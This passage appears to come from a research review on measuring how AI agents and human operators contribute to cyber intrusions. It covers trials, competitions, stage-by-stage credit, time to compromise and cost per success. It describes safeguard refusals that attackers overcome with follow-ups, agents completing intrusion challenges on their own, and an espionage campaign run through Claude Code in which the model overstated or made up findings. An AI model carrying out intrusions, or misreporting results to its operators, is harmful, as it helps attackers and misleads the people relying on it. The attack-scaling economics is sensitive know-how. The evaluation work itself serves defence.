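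The models' safeguards also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. The uplift was therefore measured with safeguards on, and an attacker using an open-weight model with its safeguards removed would lose less time. Refusals may also hide some of AI's effect in narrowing the gap between novices and experts, if they mainly affect people who don't know how to phrase a request. In the contest that Tang and colleagues studied, 91% of refusals occurred in the logs of people with little AI expertise.

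AI may also lead more novices to attempt intrusions, an effect that success rates per attempt don't capture. Aguirre and colleagues found that novices gained most on the opening questions of a chain, and suggest that part of the benefit was motivation to carry on. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut*, an analysis of competition data, reports growing participation in categories where novices had rarely succeeded. If AI doubles the number of people who attempt an intrusion, successful intrusions can double even if nobody's success rate changes.

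### The same challenges with an agent

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, returned to the same challenges with Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. Claude Code solved every one in under an hour. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the person overseeing the agent did little except work around hung processes. A script could do most of that, so the result is close to what the agent would achieve alone.

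It is tempting to credit the newer models with the whole improvement, but several things changed together.

| | Original trial | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 2025 models | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| How the AI was used | As a chatbot advising a person | As an agent running its own commands |
| The person's role | Attack the target, with up to eight hours | Give simple prompts and deal with hung processes |
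| Who the person was | A novice or technical participant | A researcher |

The move from chatbot to agent may account for a good part of the improvement. When Tang and colleagues ran Claude Code with Opus 4.1, one of the models in the RAND trial, it solved 8 of their 17 challenges with nobody directing it. Those challenges were different from RAND's, so the result doesn't show how Opus 4.1 would have done as an agent in the RAND trial. Researchers could separate the effect of the model from the effect of the interface by running Opus 4.1 as an agent on the RAND challenges and giving novices Opus 4.6 as a chatbot.

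Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model build on progress another model had left behind on a target. This is realistic, because real systems may still contain traces of an earlier break-in. But it makes credit harder to divide, since the later model's success is partly due to the earlier one. Evaluators who want a model's own success rate have to reset the target between runs.

No novices took part in the re-test. The conclusion that they could now complete these attacks rests on how little the researchers contributed. The rescue-and-spoil model shows when that inference works. Let rE and rN be the shares of failing attempts that experts and novices rescue, and hE and hN the shares of succeeding attempts that they spoil. When both groups direct the same agent, the experts' lead is

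(1 − pA)(rE − rN) + pA(hN − hE)

In the table, experts rescue 50% of failures and spoil 5% of successes, while novices rescue 10% and spoil 15% (invented numbers).

| Agent alone (pA) | Novice's team | Expert's team | Expert's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.175 | 0.545 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.725 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.775 | 0.905 | 0.13 |
| 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

As the agent's success rate approaches 100%, experts' greater skill at rescuing failing runs stops mattering, and their remaining lead over novices comes entirely from novices interfering with the agent more often. Novices can close this gap by starting the agent and leaving it alone, and then both groups succeed every time.

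When operators in every tier always succeed with the agent, levelling follows from the arithmetic. Each tier's uplift is 1 − pH, where pH is its success rate without the agent, so uplift is larger for novices because their pH is lower. It doesn't mean that the agent taught them anything or that they worked with it well.

### Novices who nearly caught up with experts

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied reverse engineering, which attackers and defenders both use to find weaknesses in compiled programs. The experiment had 24 novices and 24 experts, all self-described. Each person analysed one program with a language model's help and another without it, so the researchers could compare that person's results with and without the model.

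*Decompiling the Synergy* reports that the model raised novices' comprehension rate by about 98%, which brought them level with experts, while experts had no statistically significant gain. This is clearer evidence than the RAND trial that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts. But the study measured how quickly people understood a program, which is only one part of breaking into a network.

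The average effect on experts was small, but it combined gains and losses. According to EURECOM, a French research institute that took part in the study, experts recognized well-known algorithms two to three times as fast with the model and often spent the saved time on unfamiliar code. But in about 20% of sessions, participants pursued a false idea from the model, such as a nonexistent vulnerability, and could take up to twice as long as a result. Experts were among the most affected. Asking the model to find vulnerabilities was the only use that correlated negatively with understanding.

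Analysts who asked the model for a summary when they first looked at a piece of code, then usually named its parts themselves, had a 63% higher understanding rate than those who asked late or repeatedly. This is a correlation, and better analysts may simply have chosen this method. The assistants in the study only gave advice, whereas current agents can run a program and test whether a suspected flaw is real.

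### Elite teams in a competition

A competition run by Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, seems to contradict these results. In November 2025, 120 teams using AI agents under human oversight and 958 human-only teams attempted challenges from the same set of 36. The title of IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) sums up the usual interpretation.

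In Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, elite AI teams had the largest advantage in speed but the smallest in solve rate.

| Teams compared | AI solve rate relative to human-only | AI speed relative to human-only |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. The AI teams' overall speed advantage is uncertain, since Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as slightly slower on average.

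AI appears to level skill differences because the solve rates are compared as ratios. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI teams solved 27% of the set on average and human-only teams 16%, a difference of 11 percentage points. If elite human-only teams solved 40% (an invented figure), a ratio of 1.69 would put elite AI teams at about 68%, a difference of 28 points. AI would then have amplified skill differences as measured in percentage points, even though the ratio fell. Hack The Box also averaged the ratios for individual challenges, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that very few human-only teams solved.

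A more basic problem is that nobody measured skill before the competition. "Top 5%" refers to the final ranking within each group, or about six AI teams and 48 human-only teams. Teams also chose which group to enter. If the strongest security specialists preferred to compete without AI, the AI advantage would shrink at the top even if AI helped everyone equally. AI could also change which teams reach the top, because a team that is excellent at directing agents but mediocre at security could lead the AI ranking but finish in the middle of the human-only ranking. Comparing the top teams in each group therefore wouldn't show how much AI helps at any particular level of skill.

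### Levelling on success, amplification on scale

The evidence favours levelling when the outcome is success on a single target that agents can mostly handle. The reverse-engineering experiment supports this most strongly, and the RAND trial supports it weakly. Levelling becomes unavoidable as the agent's solo success rate approaches 100%.

Amplification is more plausible for outcomes without an upper limit, because an expert can keep getting faster or direct more agents at once. Suppose novices and experts both succeed in 90% of attempts with an agent, but a novice can make one attempt a day and an expert twenty. An evaluator who compared only success rates would find complete levelling, even though the expert breaks into an average of 18 networks a day and the novice 0.9.

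Speed and scale become more important as more teams solve every challenge, because solve rates can't distinguish between teams with perfect scores. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that two teams completed every challenge in the company's business competitions in 2024, three in 2025 and 15 in 2026. The challenges changed from year to year, so the increase is only a rough measure of progress.

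Precautions against misuse should depend on whether AI mainly helps novices (levelling) or experts (amplification). Levelling increases the number of capable attackers, while amplification lets the same few attackers do more damage. Both can happen at once, so an evaluator should report success rates by skill tier, along with the number of targets each operator can handle.

### Targets that could still reward expertise

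Security knowledge should matter most where agents still fail for reasons that an operator can fix. Networks with active defenders may be one such case, because retries are riskier there and a novice can't easily make up for poor judgment by running the agent again. Sperisen and colleagues argue that passive, vulnerable systems are becoming too easy to be useful tests and that evaluators should add people who can detect an attack and respond. Such tests cost more, and their results also depend on the defenders' skill.

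Expertise may also help on large networks with many possible routes, where the operator has to decide which one is worth the time. The switch from SeaCMS to GoFinance in the trial by Yu and colleagues was such a decision, though a script might have made it too.

On other targets, experts may do better by doing the work themselves. In the same trial, only people working without AI got through the gateway. Tang and colleagues found that reverse engineering was the only category in which human teams solved a larger share of challenges than agents did, by about 10 percentage points. But the agents' figure is an average that includes weak agents, and the best agent solved two of the three challenges.

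Security knowledge helps when it is hard to tell whether an attack has worked, because a novice may believe an agent's false report of success. That mistake matters more to a company paying for a penetration test than to a criminal, who will soon find that the access doesn't work.

To test how operator expertise changes the result, evaluators need novices and experts to direct the same agent against the same target, and they also need runs of the agent alone. If experts using the agent succeed more often than both novices using it and the agent alone, operator expertise probably still adds something. Evaluators could also train a random half of the operators in each tier to direct agents. They can't turn novices into security experts for a trial, but they can teach operators to direct agents in a few days and measure what that skill adds at each level of security knowledge.

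## Crediting each stage of an intrusion

An operator rescues a failing attempt at a particular point, such as the move from the outer zone to the internal networks, but the success rate for the whole intrusion doesn't show where. Dividing the intrusion into stages can show this, but the stages are hard to compare because the attempts that reach a late stage differ, as a group, from all the attempts that began.

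### Naming the stages

The Cyber Kill Chain, a model from the defense company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The last covers whatever the attacker came to do, such as stealing data. MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of attackers' behavior, has a larger vocabulary, made up of tactics (an attacker's goals) and techniques (ways of achieving them). The version used in recent studies has 14 tactics, including initial access, lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to others) and exfiltration (copying data out).

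Murray, Quarks and colleagues chose ATT&CK for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) because its tactics can describe both a hobbyist's simple attack and a long operation by a state. But attackers may repeat tactics, skip them or use them in a different order. Calculating stage success rates requires stages that every successful attempt passes in the same order, so evaluators usually have to define their own for a trial. On a network like the one Yu and colleagues used, these could be a foothold in the outer zone, access to the internal networks, and control of a named machine.

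### Multiplying the stage rates

Let q1 be the share of attempts that pass the first stage, q2 the share of those that also pass the second, and so on. With three stages, the overall success rate is

p = q1 × q2 × q3

Dividing the team's rate by the human-alone rate therefore gives a product of stage ratios, and taking logarithms turns it into a sum:

ln(pHA/pH) = ln(q1,HA/q1,H) + ln(q2,HA/q2,H) + ln(q3,HA/q3,H)

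In this invented example, the person and the agent have different strengths, and the team assigns each stage to whichever is better at it.

| | Foothold | Internal access | Control of the target | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.135 |
| Agent alone | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.057 |
| Team | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.285 |
| Team divided by human | 1.06 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.11 |
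| Team divided by agent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The logarithms of the ratios in the fourth row are 0.054, 0.693 and 0, which add up to 0.747. Internal access therefore accounts for 93% of the AI uplift on the log scale. The operator's whole contribution comes at the final stage.

The percentage points credited to each stage depend on the order in which the agent takes over from the person. If the agent takes over the foothold stage first, the success rate rises by 0.75 points, and taking over internal access then adds 14.25. In the opposite order, the foothold stage adds 1.5 points and internal access adds 13.5. The log shares are the same in either order, but they are undefined if no attempt in a condition passes some stage.

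Small gains at many stages can matter as much as a large gain at one. An agent with a 95% chance of success at each step would complete a 32-step attack like the one in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* 19% of the time. Raising its chance at each step to 99% would raise its completion rate to 72%.

### Specialization as a source of interaction

The team's success rate of 28.5% exceeds the sum of the two solo rates, 19.2%. With p0 at zero, the interaction contrast is +0.093, although neither member makes the other better at anything. The team also beats the independent-attempts benchmark of 18.4%. Attackers working separately must each pass all three stages, so the person's skill at the final stage is wasted whenever they fail to get inside.

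A positive contrast is therefore weak evidence of good teamwork. A team that succeeded in 20% of attempts would beat the sum of its members' individual success rates but fall well short of the 28.5% that a clean division of labor could achieve. The shortfall might come from poor handovers or from giving a stage to the wrong member. A team that exceeded 28.5% would have to do better at some stage than either member does alone.

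Specialization doesn't guarantee a positive contrast, because success rates can't exceed 100%. If the person's stage rates were 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 and the agent's were 0.95, 0.6 and 0.95, their solo success rates would be about 49% and 54%. The best division of labor would succeed 81% of the time, and the contrast would be about −0.22. The team would still have synergy, as it always does when each member is better at some stage and handovers don't reduce the chance of success.

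### Who survives to the later stages

The product formula is always correct as a description of what happened, but its stage ratios can credit the wrong stage. Random assignment makes the two arms of a trial similar at the start, but the people who get through the first stage may differ between arms.

Suppose each arm has 100 people, half of them strong and half weak. AI helps the weak people get through the first stage but doesn't help anyone at the second, where strong people succeed 60% of the time and weak people 20%.

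| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong people who pass the first stage | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Weak people who pass the first stage | 5 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Strong people who also pass the second | 27 | 27 |
| Weak people who also pass the second | 1 | 9 |
| Apparent success rate at the second stage | 28 of 50 (56%) | 36 of 90 (40%) |

AI seems to make people worse at the second stage only because it helps weaker people reach it. The overall comparison, 28 successes against 36, remains fair. Comparing people of equal skill would remove the error here, but in a real trial, nobody can measure every difference that matters.

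The main result of Yu and colleagues' trial mostly avoids this problem. All 40 participants gained a foothold in the outer zone, so nobody had dropped out before the next stage, gaining internal access. The rise in internal access from 15% to 65% can therefore be credited to that stage, although some footholds may have been more useful than others.

The results after entry are harder to interpret. Among those who got inside, people working without AI had findings on about as many assets, on average, as the human-AI teams. But the three who got in without AI were probably unusually capable, while the 13 teams probably included people who would have failed to get in without it. If so, AI could have helped inside the network even though the averages were similar.

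### Starting from the same checkpoint

The remedy is to start every condition from the same checkpoint. To test the final stage, for example, the evaluator gives every person, agent and team the same access to the same internal machine and the same notes on how the earlier stages went. The stage rate then describes everyone in the condition, including those who would have failed an earlier stage. This also yields more data on late stages, since in the invented example only 27 of 100 people working alone would otherwise reach the final stage.

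Some tests accidentally start partway through an intrusion. The setup error in AISI's hardened range let the GPT-6 models skip the externally exposed machines, so their perfect record covers only the later stages. Sperisen and colleagues also saw a model get a head start by building on another model's progress.

Checkpoints have a drawback when early choices shape later ones. Attackers who found their own way in may have learned things about the network that a page of notes leaves out. They may also have used up most of their time or alerted the defenders. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* makes the related point that evaluators need to test whole operations, in which each decision depends on earlier ones, as well as separate skills.

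A badly placed checkpoint could have hidden a difference between the teams and the agent in the trial by Yu and colleagues. Nearly all the successful teams got inside through GoFinance. If everyone had started with control of it, the trial would have measured movement through the internal networks well, but it would have removed the choice between GoFinance and SeaCMS, which may be what separated the teams from the agent.

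Evaluators can limit the loss by copying the checkpoints from real runs in each condition instead of inventing them. They should also run some attempts from beginning to end. If the success rates measured from the checkpoints multiply to 28% but only 15% of full attempts succeed, something carried over from the early stages is lowering success in the later ones.

### Early gains for novices

Novices in the RAND trial gained more on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, a mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue, and distinguish it from "execution" uplift, which would help equally with every task.

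The pattern could also arise if AI helped only early in the chain and that advantage persisted. Suppose AI raises the share of novices who answer the first question from 50% to 80%, and everyone who answers it then has a 60% chance at each of the next three. The uplift falls from 30 points on the first question to 6.5 points on the fourth (17.3% against 10.8%), but the ratio stays at 1.6, so the early advantage isn't lost. Counting only the novices who reach each question would avoid this shrinkage but bring back survivor bias. Starting some novices at the later questions would be a better test of execution uplift.

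The finding also describes people advised by 2025 chatbots. Claude Code has since solved all the challenges, so novices probably now need help at different stages.

### Where operators intervened

Yu and colleagues sorted the 1,131 interventions in their trial by what the agent was doing at the time.

| Activity | Interventions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Post-exploitation (using access already gained to go further) | 346 | 30.6% |
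| Gathering information about the network | 232 | 20.5% |
| Organizing and reporting results | 209 | 18.5% |
| Choosing, carrying out and verifying attacks | 344 | 30.4% |

Operators intervened more often during post-exploitation than during any other single activity, and 18 of the 20 intervened there. They were also more restrictive. Limits and stop orders made up 29.2% of post-exploitation interventions, compared with 21.5% of all interventions, while instructions about what to do next made up 39.6%, compared with 48.1% overall.

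This fits what practitioners report. Of the survey respondents who answered about post-exploitation, 81.9% used language models in more than a quarter of cases, but only 38.4% thought the models could handle this stage alone or with limited checking.

However, operators didn't necessarily add the most at the stages where they intervened most. They may have intervened often at a stage because the agent spent a long time on it or stopped to ask more questions. Interventions during reporting could affect a team's score but couldn't help it break in. Interventions also vary greatly in importance. A06 approved a routing test that the agent had proposed, and the test opened a way into the internal networks. That approval counts as one of 1,131 interventions. Whether it deserves much credit depends on whether the agent would have run the test without asking.

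### Risk models and bottlenecks

Murray and colleagues use the stage product to estimate damage from cyberattacks. In each of nine scenarios, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per success. They calculate the probability of success by multiplying the success rates of the ATT&CK tactics that the attack needs. Experts estimate each tactic's success rate assuming the previous tactic succeeded, first without useful AI and then with AI at several levels of benchmark performance.

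Nine human experts made these estimates for one ransomware scenario, and simulated experts running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 made them for the rest. The models suggest that AI helps most with initial access, execution (running malicious code) and impact (the final damage, such as encrypting files). Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The estimates are also judgments about attackers who have AI, and none covers an AI agent working alone, so they can show where AI helps but not how much the human operator adds.

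When an attack can't begin without reconnaissance, they sometimes set the success rate for reconnaissance at 100% and count failures as attacks that never started. RAND's onboarding uplift could then appear as more attempts instead of a higher success rate per attempt. A trial that recruits people and tells them to attack a network would miss part of that effect.

In the models, every included tactic is necessary, but an attacker can use alternative techniques within a tactic. Suppose one technique has a 30% chance of working and another a 40% chance, independently. An attacker who can try both succeeds 58% of the time, while one with time for only one succeeds at most 40% of the time. A team could therefore gain even if neither member is better than the other at anything, because the person can try one technique while the agent tries the other.

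A related approach is to identify bottlenecks, the stages that present significant hurdles to attackers. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real attacks and selected seven typical attack chains. They then used records of past breaches and experts' cost estimates to find the bottlenecks.

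Because the formula multiplies the success rates of the stages, perfect help can raise the overall rate most at the stage where the person succeeds least often. In the invented example, perfect help with the foothold would multiply the person's overall success rate by at most 1/0.90, or about 1.1, while perfect help with internal access could multiply it by 1/0.30, or about 3.3. Aguirre and colleagues similarly recommend measuring bottleneck tasks, where a small uplift could quickly lead to more successful attacks. But Rodriguez and colleagues define bottlenecks by cost as well as difficulty. A stage that always succeeds after a month of expert work has a success rate of 100%, so the formula would not identify it as a bottleneck.

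In their tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, solved 40% of challenges about avoiding detection, 30% of those about developing malware, 11% of those about gathering information and 6% of those about exploiting vulnerabilities. Each skill had its own challenges, so some of the differences may reflect how hard the challenges were. The figures are far out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but they show that a test of one stage can be misleading about the others.

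### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic credited AI with 80 to 90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025. The attackers used Claude Code, and Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored them. It confirmed a handful of break-ins. Anthropic's full report divides the campaign into six phases. People dominated only the first, setting up the campaign. In later phases, they mainly gave approval before the AI exploited a weakness, used stolen credentials to move through a network, or copied out data. In its summary, Anthropic estimates that people made four to six critical decisions per campaign.

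The human share again depends on the unit. In the two sequences for which Anthropic gives times, the operators accounted for between about 1% and 14% of the time, but they gave 100% of the approvals at the critical points.

None of these figures measures the counterfactual share, meaning how much the success rate would have fallen without the people or without the AI. In each of the invented cases below, the AI performs 90% of the actions and the team succeeds in 10% of attempts.

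| Case | Human alone | Agent alone | AI uplift | Operator's increment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator approves every request | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0 |
| The operator's decisions are essential | 0.01 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Skilled operators could have done the work by hand | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

An approval step counts as a stage. If the software stops until somebody approves, the agent alone has a success rate of zero at that stage and overall, even if the approval takes one second. But a script that approved every request would remove this obstacle, so the operators' contribution at approval steps depends on the requests they rejected or changed. Anthropic doesn't report how many there were.

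The operators had to check the model's claims because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, including credentials that didn't work. An agent can find out for itself that a password fails, but it may be worse at noticing that the "secret" document it found is public. A mistake like that could waste the rest of an attack.

Anthropic could also see only what happened in Claude, so any checking or planning the operators did elsewhere would be missing from its logs, making the human share look too small. The group was well resourced and might have broken into some of the same organizations without Claude, using its own hackers or another model. Anthropic's evidence that a human team would have needed vastly more time better supports the claim that Claude increased the speed and scale of the intrusions than the claim that it raised the chance of success against each target.

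### What 832 misuse cases add

A single campaign can't show how attackers usually divide the work. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) maps the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 onto ATT&CK. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to map, so it may not represent attackers in general.

Most of the attackers used AI to prepare. Of the 832, 560 (67%) used it to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes a shift during the year toward activity inside compromised networks. Use of AI to find accounts there rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%.

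An attacker has to get inside a network before moving through it, and the analysis doesn't report how many did, so the 6.5% doesn't show that AI adds little to lateral movement. If, hypothetically, only 60 of the 832 had got inside, the same 54 would be 90% of those who could use such help. Some may also have lost their accounts before reaching that stage. The data can't measure uplift at any stage because they record what people asked the AI to do, without success rates or a comparison group.

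The analysis is more useful for showing what a list of stages leaves out. The group behind the 2025 campaign used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk attackers used a comparable range, yet this group received the highest possible risk score. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the group's software, which let the AI link the stages and decide what to do next, a capability that ATT&CK has no category for.

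Decisions between stages cause the same difficulty in a trial. The switch from SeaCMS to GoFinance was not part of gaining a foothold or moving through the network, so a table of stage rates would credit it to whichever stage came next. An evaluator can instead treat the choice of path as its own stage. Every condition would start from a checkpoint where both applications were already known, and the evaluator would record how often each condition pursued the application that led into the network.

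## Time to compromise and cost per success

When nearly every attempt succeeds, as with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range, only time and cost can show which attacker is better or whether a human operator helps. Zorz reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

### Attempts that run out of time

Time to compromise is how long an attempt takes to reach its goal. If an attempt hits the time limit first, its time to compromise is censored, meaning the evaluator knows only that success would have taken longer than the limit, if it came at all. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are an example because, according to Thesis9, AISI thinks the model might have succeeded with more time.

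In an invented example, an agent alone makes ten attempts and teams make ten in total, with an eight-hour limit on each attempt. The agent gets in after 1, 3 and 6 hours, a server fault ends one attempt after 4 hours, and the other six reach the limit. The teams get in after 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7 hours, and their other two attempts reach the limit.

A survival curve shows the share of attempts that have not yet succeeded at each moment. The standard estimate, the Kaplan–Meier curve, starts at 1. Whenever an attempt succeeds, the evaluator multiplies the curve by the fraction of running attempts that did not succeed at that moment. For the agent, this gives 9/10 after one hour, 9/10 × 8/9 = 0.80 after three, and 0.80 × 6/7 ≈ 0.69 after six. The last denominator is 7 rather than 8 because the fault had already removed one run.

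| Hours elapsed | Agent alone, not yet in | Team, not yet in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.20 |

Half the teams break in by hour 5, which is their median time to compromise. The agent has no median within the time limit because most of its runs never break in.

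The restricted mean time avoids this problem by averaging over all attempts and counting each one only up to the limit. It equals the area under the survival curve. For the teams it is 5.3 hours, and for the agent it is 1 + 0.90 × 2 + 0.80 × 3 + 0.69 × 2, or about 6.6 hours. The operator saves about 1.3 hours on average. With a three-hour limit, however, the agent would be slightly faster, at 2.8 hours against 2.9 for the teams, so evaluators should fix the limit before the trial.

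The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that censored attempts would have done about as well as the others if they had continued. That is reasonable for GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run on Zero Energy, which an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short, but not for attempts an operator abandons, since people usually give up when an attempt is going badly. Evaluators should treat abandoned attempts as if they had run to the time limit without succeeding.

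Agents also stop early. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) reports a test of agents and ten professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines. An agent based on OpenAI's Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and one called CyAgent in just under two hours. Both had fewer valid findings than the best professionals, so their short running times are not evidence that they worked faster. The researchers ran their own system, ARTEMIS, for 16 hours but scored only the first 10 to keep the comparison with people fair.

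Evaluators can also plot the curve against tokens instead of hours. AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones, a company attack, so its seven unfinished runs are censored at that budget.

### Comparing only those who finished

In the RAND trial, Aguirre and colleagues found that novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Neither result was statistically significant. The comparison may also have survivor bias. Completion of the easiest attack chain was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants, so the finishers with AI probably included people who would have failed without it.

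This bias can go in either direction. In the invented example below, each row describes 100 novices with an eight-hour limit. Twenty finish with or without AI, another 20 finish only with it, and the remaining 60 do not finish either way.

| Condition | Time for those who finish either way | Time for those who finish only with AI | Average among finishers | Restricted mean, all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
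| No AI | 2 hours | Never finish | 2 hours | 6.8 hours |
| AI speeds up skilled people and helps others finish slowly | 1 hour | 6 hours | 3.5 hours | 6.2 hours |
| AI only gives less skilled people quick answers | 2 hours | 0.5 hours | 1.25 hours | 5.3 hours |

In the middle row, AI halves the time skilled people need, but the average finisher looks slower because less skilled people now finish too. In the bottom row, finishers look 1.6 times faster, although AI saves no time for anyone who could already finish. The restricted mean includes every randomized participant, so it improves in both cases. It combines finishing faster with finishing more often, so evaluators should report the completion rate next to it.

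The gap between RAND's speedups of 2.2 and 1.4 is especially hard to interpret because novices, who had the larger speedup, also had the larger change in who finished. Speed comparisons from Hack The Box's competition have a similar weakness, since about 73% of the AI teams completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of human-only teams, according to Help Net Security.

### What a success costs

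Cost per success is the expected cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to compare language models with each other and with human experts. If attempts are independent, the average number needed for one success is 1/p, where p is the success rate. An agent that never succeeds has an infinite cost per success.

Suppose an agent run costs $20 and succeeds 30% of the time (invented figures). Each success then costs an average of $20/0.30, or about $67. If adding $200 of operator time to each run raises the success rate to 80%, the cost per success rises to $220/0.80 = $275, about four times as much.

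With c as the cost of an agent run, the operator lowers the cost per success only if the operator's time costs less than

c × (pHA/pA − 1)

In the example this is $33, or 33 minutes at $60 an hour.

Reliability can also rise while cost per success falls, if the improvement is cheap enough. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent given automatically computed advice about promising attack routes. With this advice, its success rate rose from 20.0% to 42.9%, and its cost per success fell from $0.32 to $0.12. Most of that fall came from the higher success rate, but each attempt also became about a fifth cheaper.

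Cost per success can be misleading when attackers succeed on different targets. The table uses the average costs that Tang and colleagues published for each type of challenge in their contest.

| Agent and model | Solved, of 17 | Total model usage | Cost per solved challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 3.5 | 3 | $9 | $3.10 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | $57 | $5.22 |
| Proprietary agent, Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | $95 | $7.94 |
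| Proprietary agent, Opus 4.1 | 10 | $420 | $42 |

The agent with the lowest cost per success solved only three challenges. The best agent cost about $0.20 per solved challenge in cryptography, but $28 per solved challenge in a mixed category where it failed three of five. An attacker who needs to compromise a hard target can't substitute several cheap successes on easy ones, so evaluators should calculate the cost for each target separately.

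The calculation also requires the mean cost of a run, but the $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra is a median. If eleven runs cost $168 and one cost $1,000, the median would still be $168, but each success would cost $237 on average. The model's quickest run cost about $50, which is an even worse estimate of the mean.

### Confidence intervals for cost ratios

Small trials leave the cost per success very uncertain, because the success rate is in the denominator. If the 30% rate in the example comes from 3 successes in 10 runs, its 95% interval is about 7% to 65%. The cost per success could then be anywhere from $31 to $300, a range that extends much further above the $67 estimate than below it. If all ten runs fail, the evaluator can say only that a success probably costs more than about $77.

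To compare two conditions, the evaluator can calculate an interval for the logarithm of the cost ratio and convert its endpoints back to ratios. If the teams succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts, a success with an operator costs 4.1 times as much as one without, with an approximate interval from 1.5 to 11. This calculation treats the cost per attempt as known.

Failed runs often cost more than successful ones because they use up the whole budget. The bootstrap can account for this by repeatedly sampling the recorded runs with replacement, keeping each run's cost and outcome together. It works poorly when there are few successes. If 3 of 10 runs succeed, about 2.8% of the samples contain no successes, which makes their cost per success infinite. The usual 95% interval excludes only the top 2.5% of samples, so it has no upper limit.

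### One operator and several agents

An attacker can spend money on more agents instead of an operator. Suppose five agents from the invented survival data attack separate copies of a target at once, at a total cost of $100. If their runs are independent, the chance that none has succeeded by a given time is a single agent's survival probability at that time raised to the fifth power. At least one gets in within eight hours 85% of the time, and the restricted mean time to compromise falls to 3.5 hours. One agent with an operator costs $220, succeeds 80% of the time and has a restricted mean of 5.3 hours.

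An operator can also supervise several agents at once. Operators in the trial by Yu and colleagues intervened about 57 times per eight-hour attempt. If each intervention took two minutes (an invented figure), one agent would need almost two hours of attention, and a single operator could handle at most four. But requests would often coincide. If the four agents needed help at independent times, then for any one agent, at least one of the other three would be occupying or waiting for the operator more than half the time.

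The success rate therefore probably falls as the operator supervises more agents, while the supervision cost per run also falls. The invented figures below assume that the agents attack different targets and that a day of the operator's time costs $200.

| Agents per operator | Success rate per run | Cost per run | Cost per success | Successes per operator per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | $220 | $275 | 0.8 |
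| 4 | 0.70 | $70 | $100 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.50 | $40 | $80 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 0.35 | $30 | $86 | 7.0 |
| No operator | 0.30 | $20 | $67 | Not applicable |

An attacker who wants to compromise one particular company would give an agent the operator's full attention, while an attacker who would accept any company gets the lowest cost per success with no operator. A trial that pairs every operator with one agent can't measure how quickly the success rate falls as operators divide their attention among more agents, so evaluators interested in large-scale attacks should vary the number of agents per operator.

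### What the published costs leave out

*CAI* (2025), which describes an agent framework by the company Alias Robotics, reports the largest published gap between human and AI costs. Using the framework on 54 capture-the-flag challenges cost $109, compared with $17,218 for people.

| Test | Reported cost | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sperisen and colleagues, re-test of the RAND challenges | Under $20 for all challenges | Model usage | The person who dealt with hung processes |
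| Tang and colleagues, best agent | $96.32 for 17 challenges | Model usage, including failures | The developers' time when they later guided the agent |
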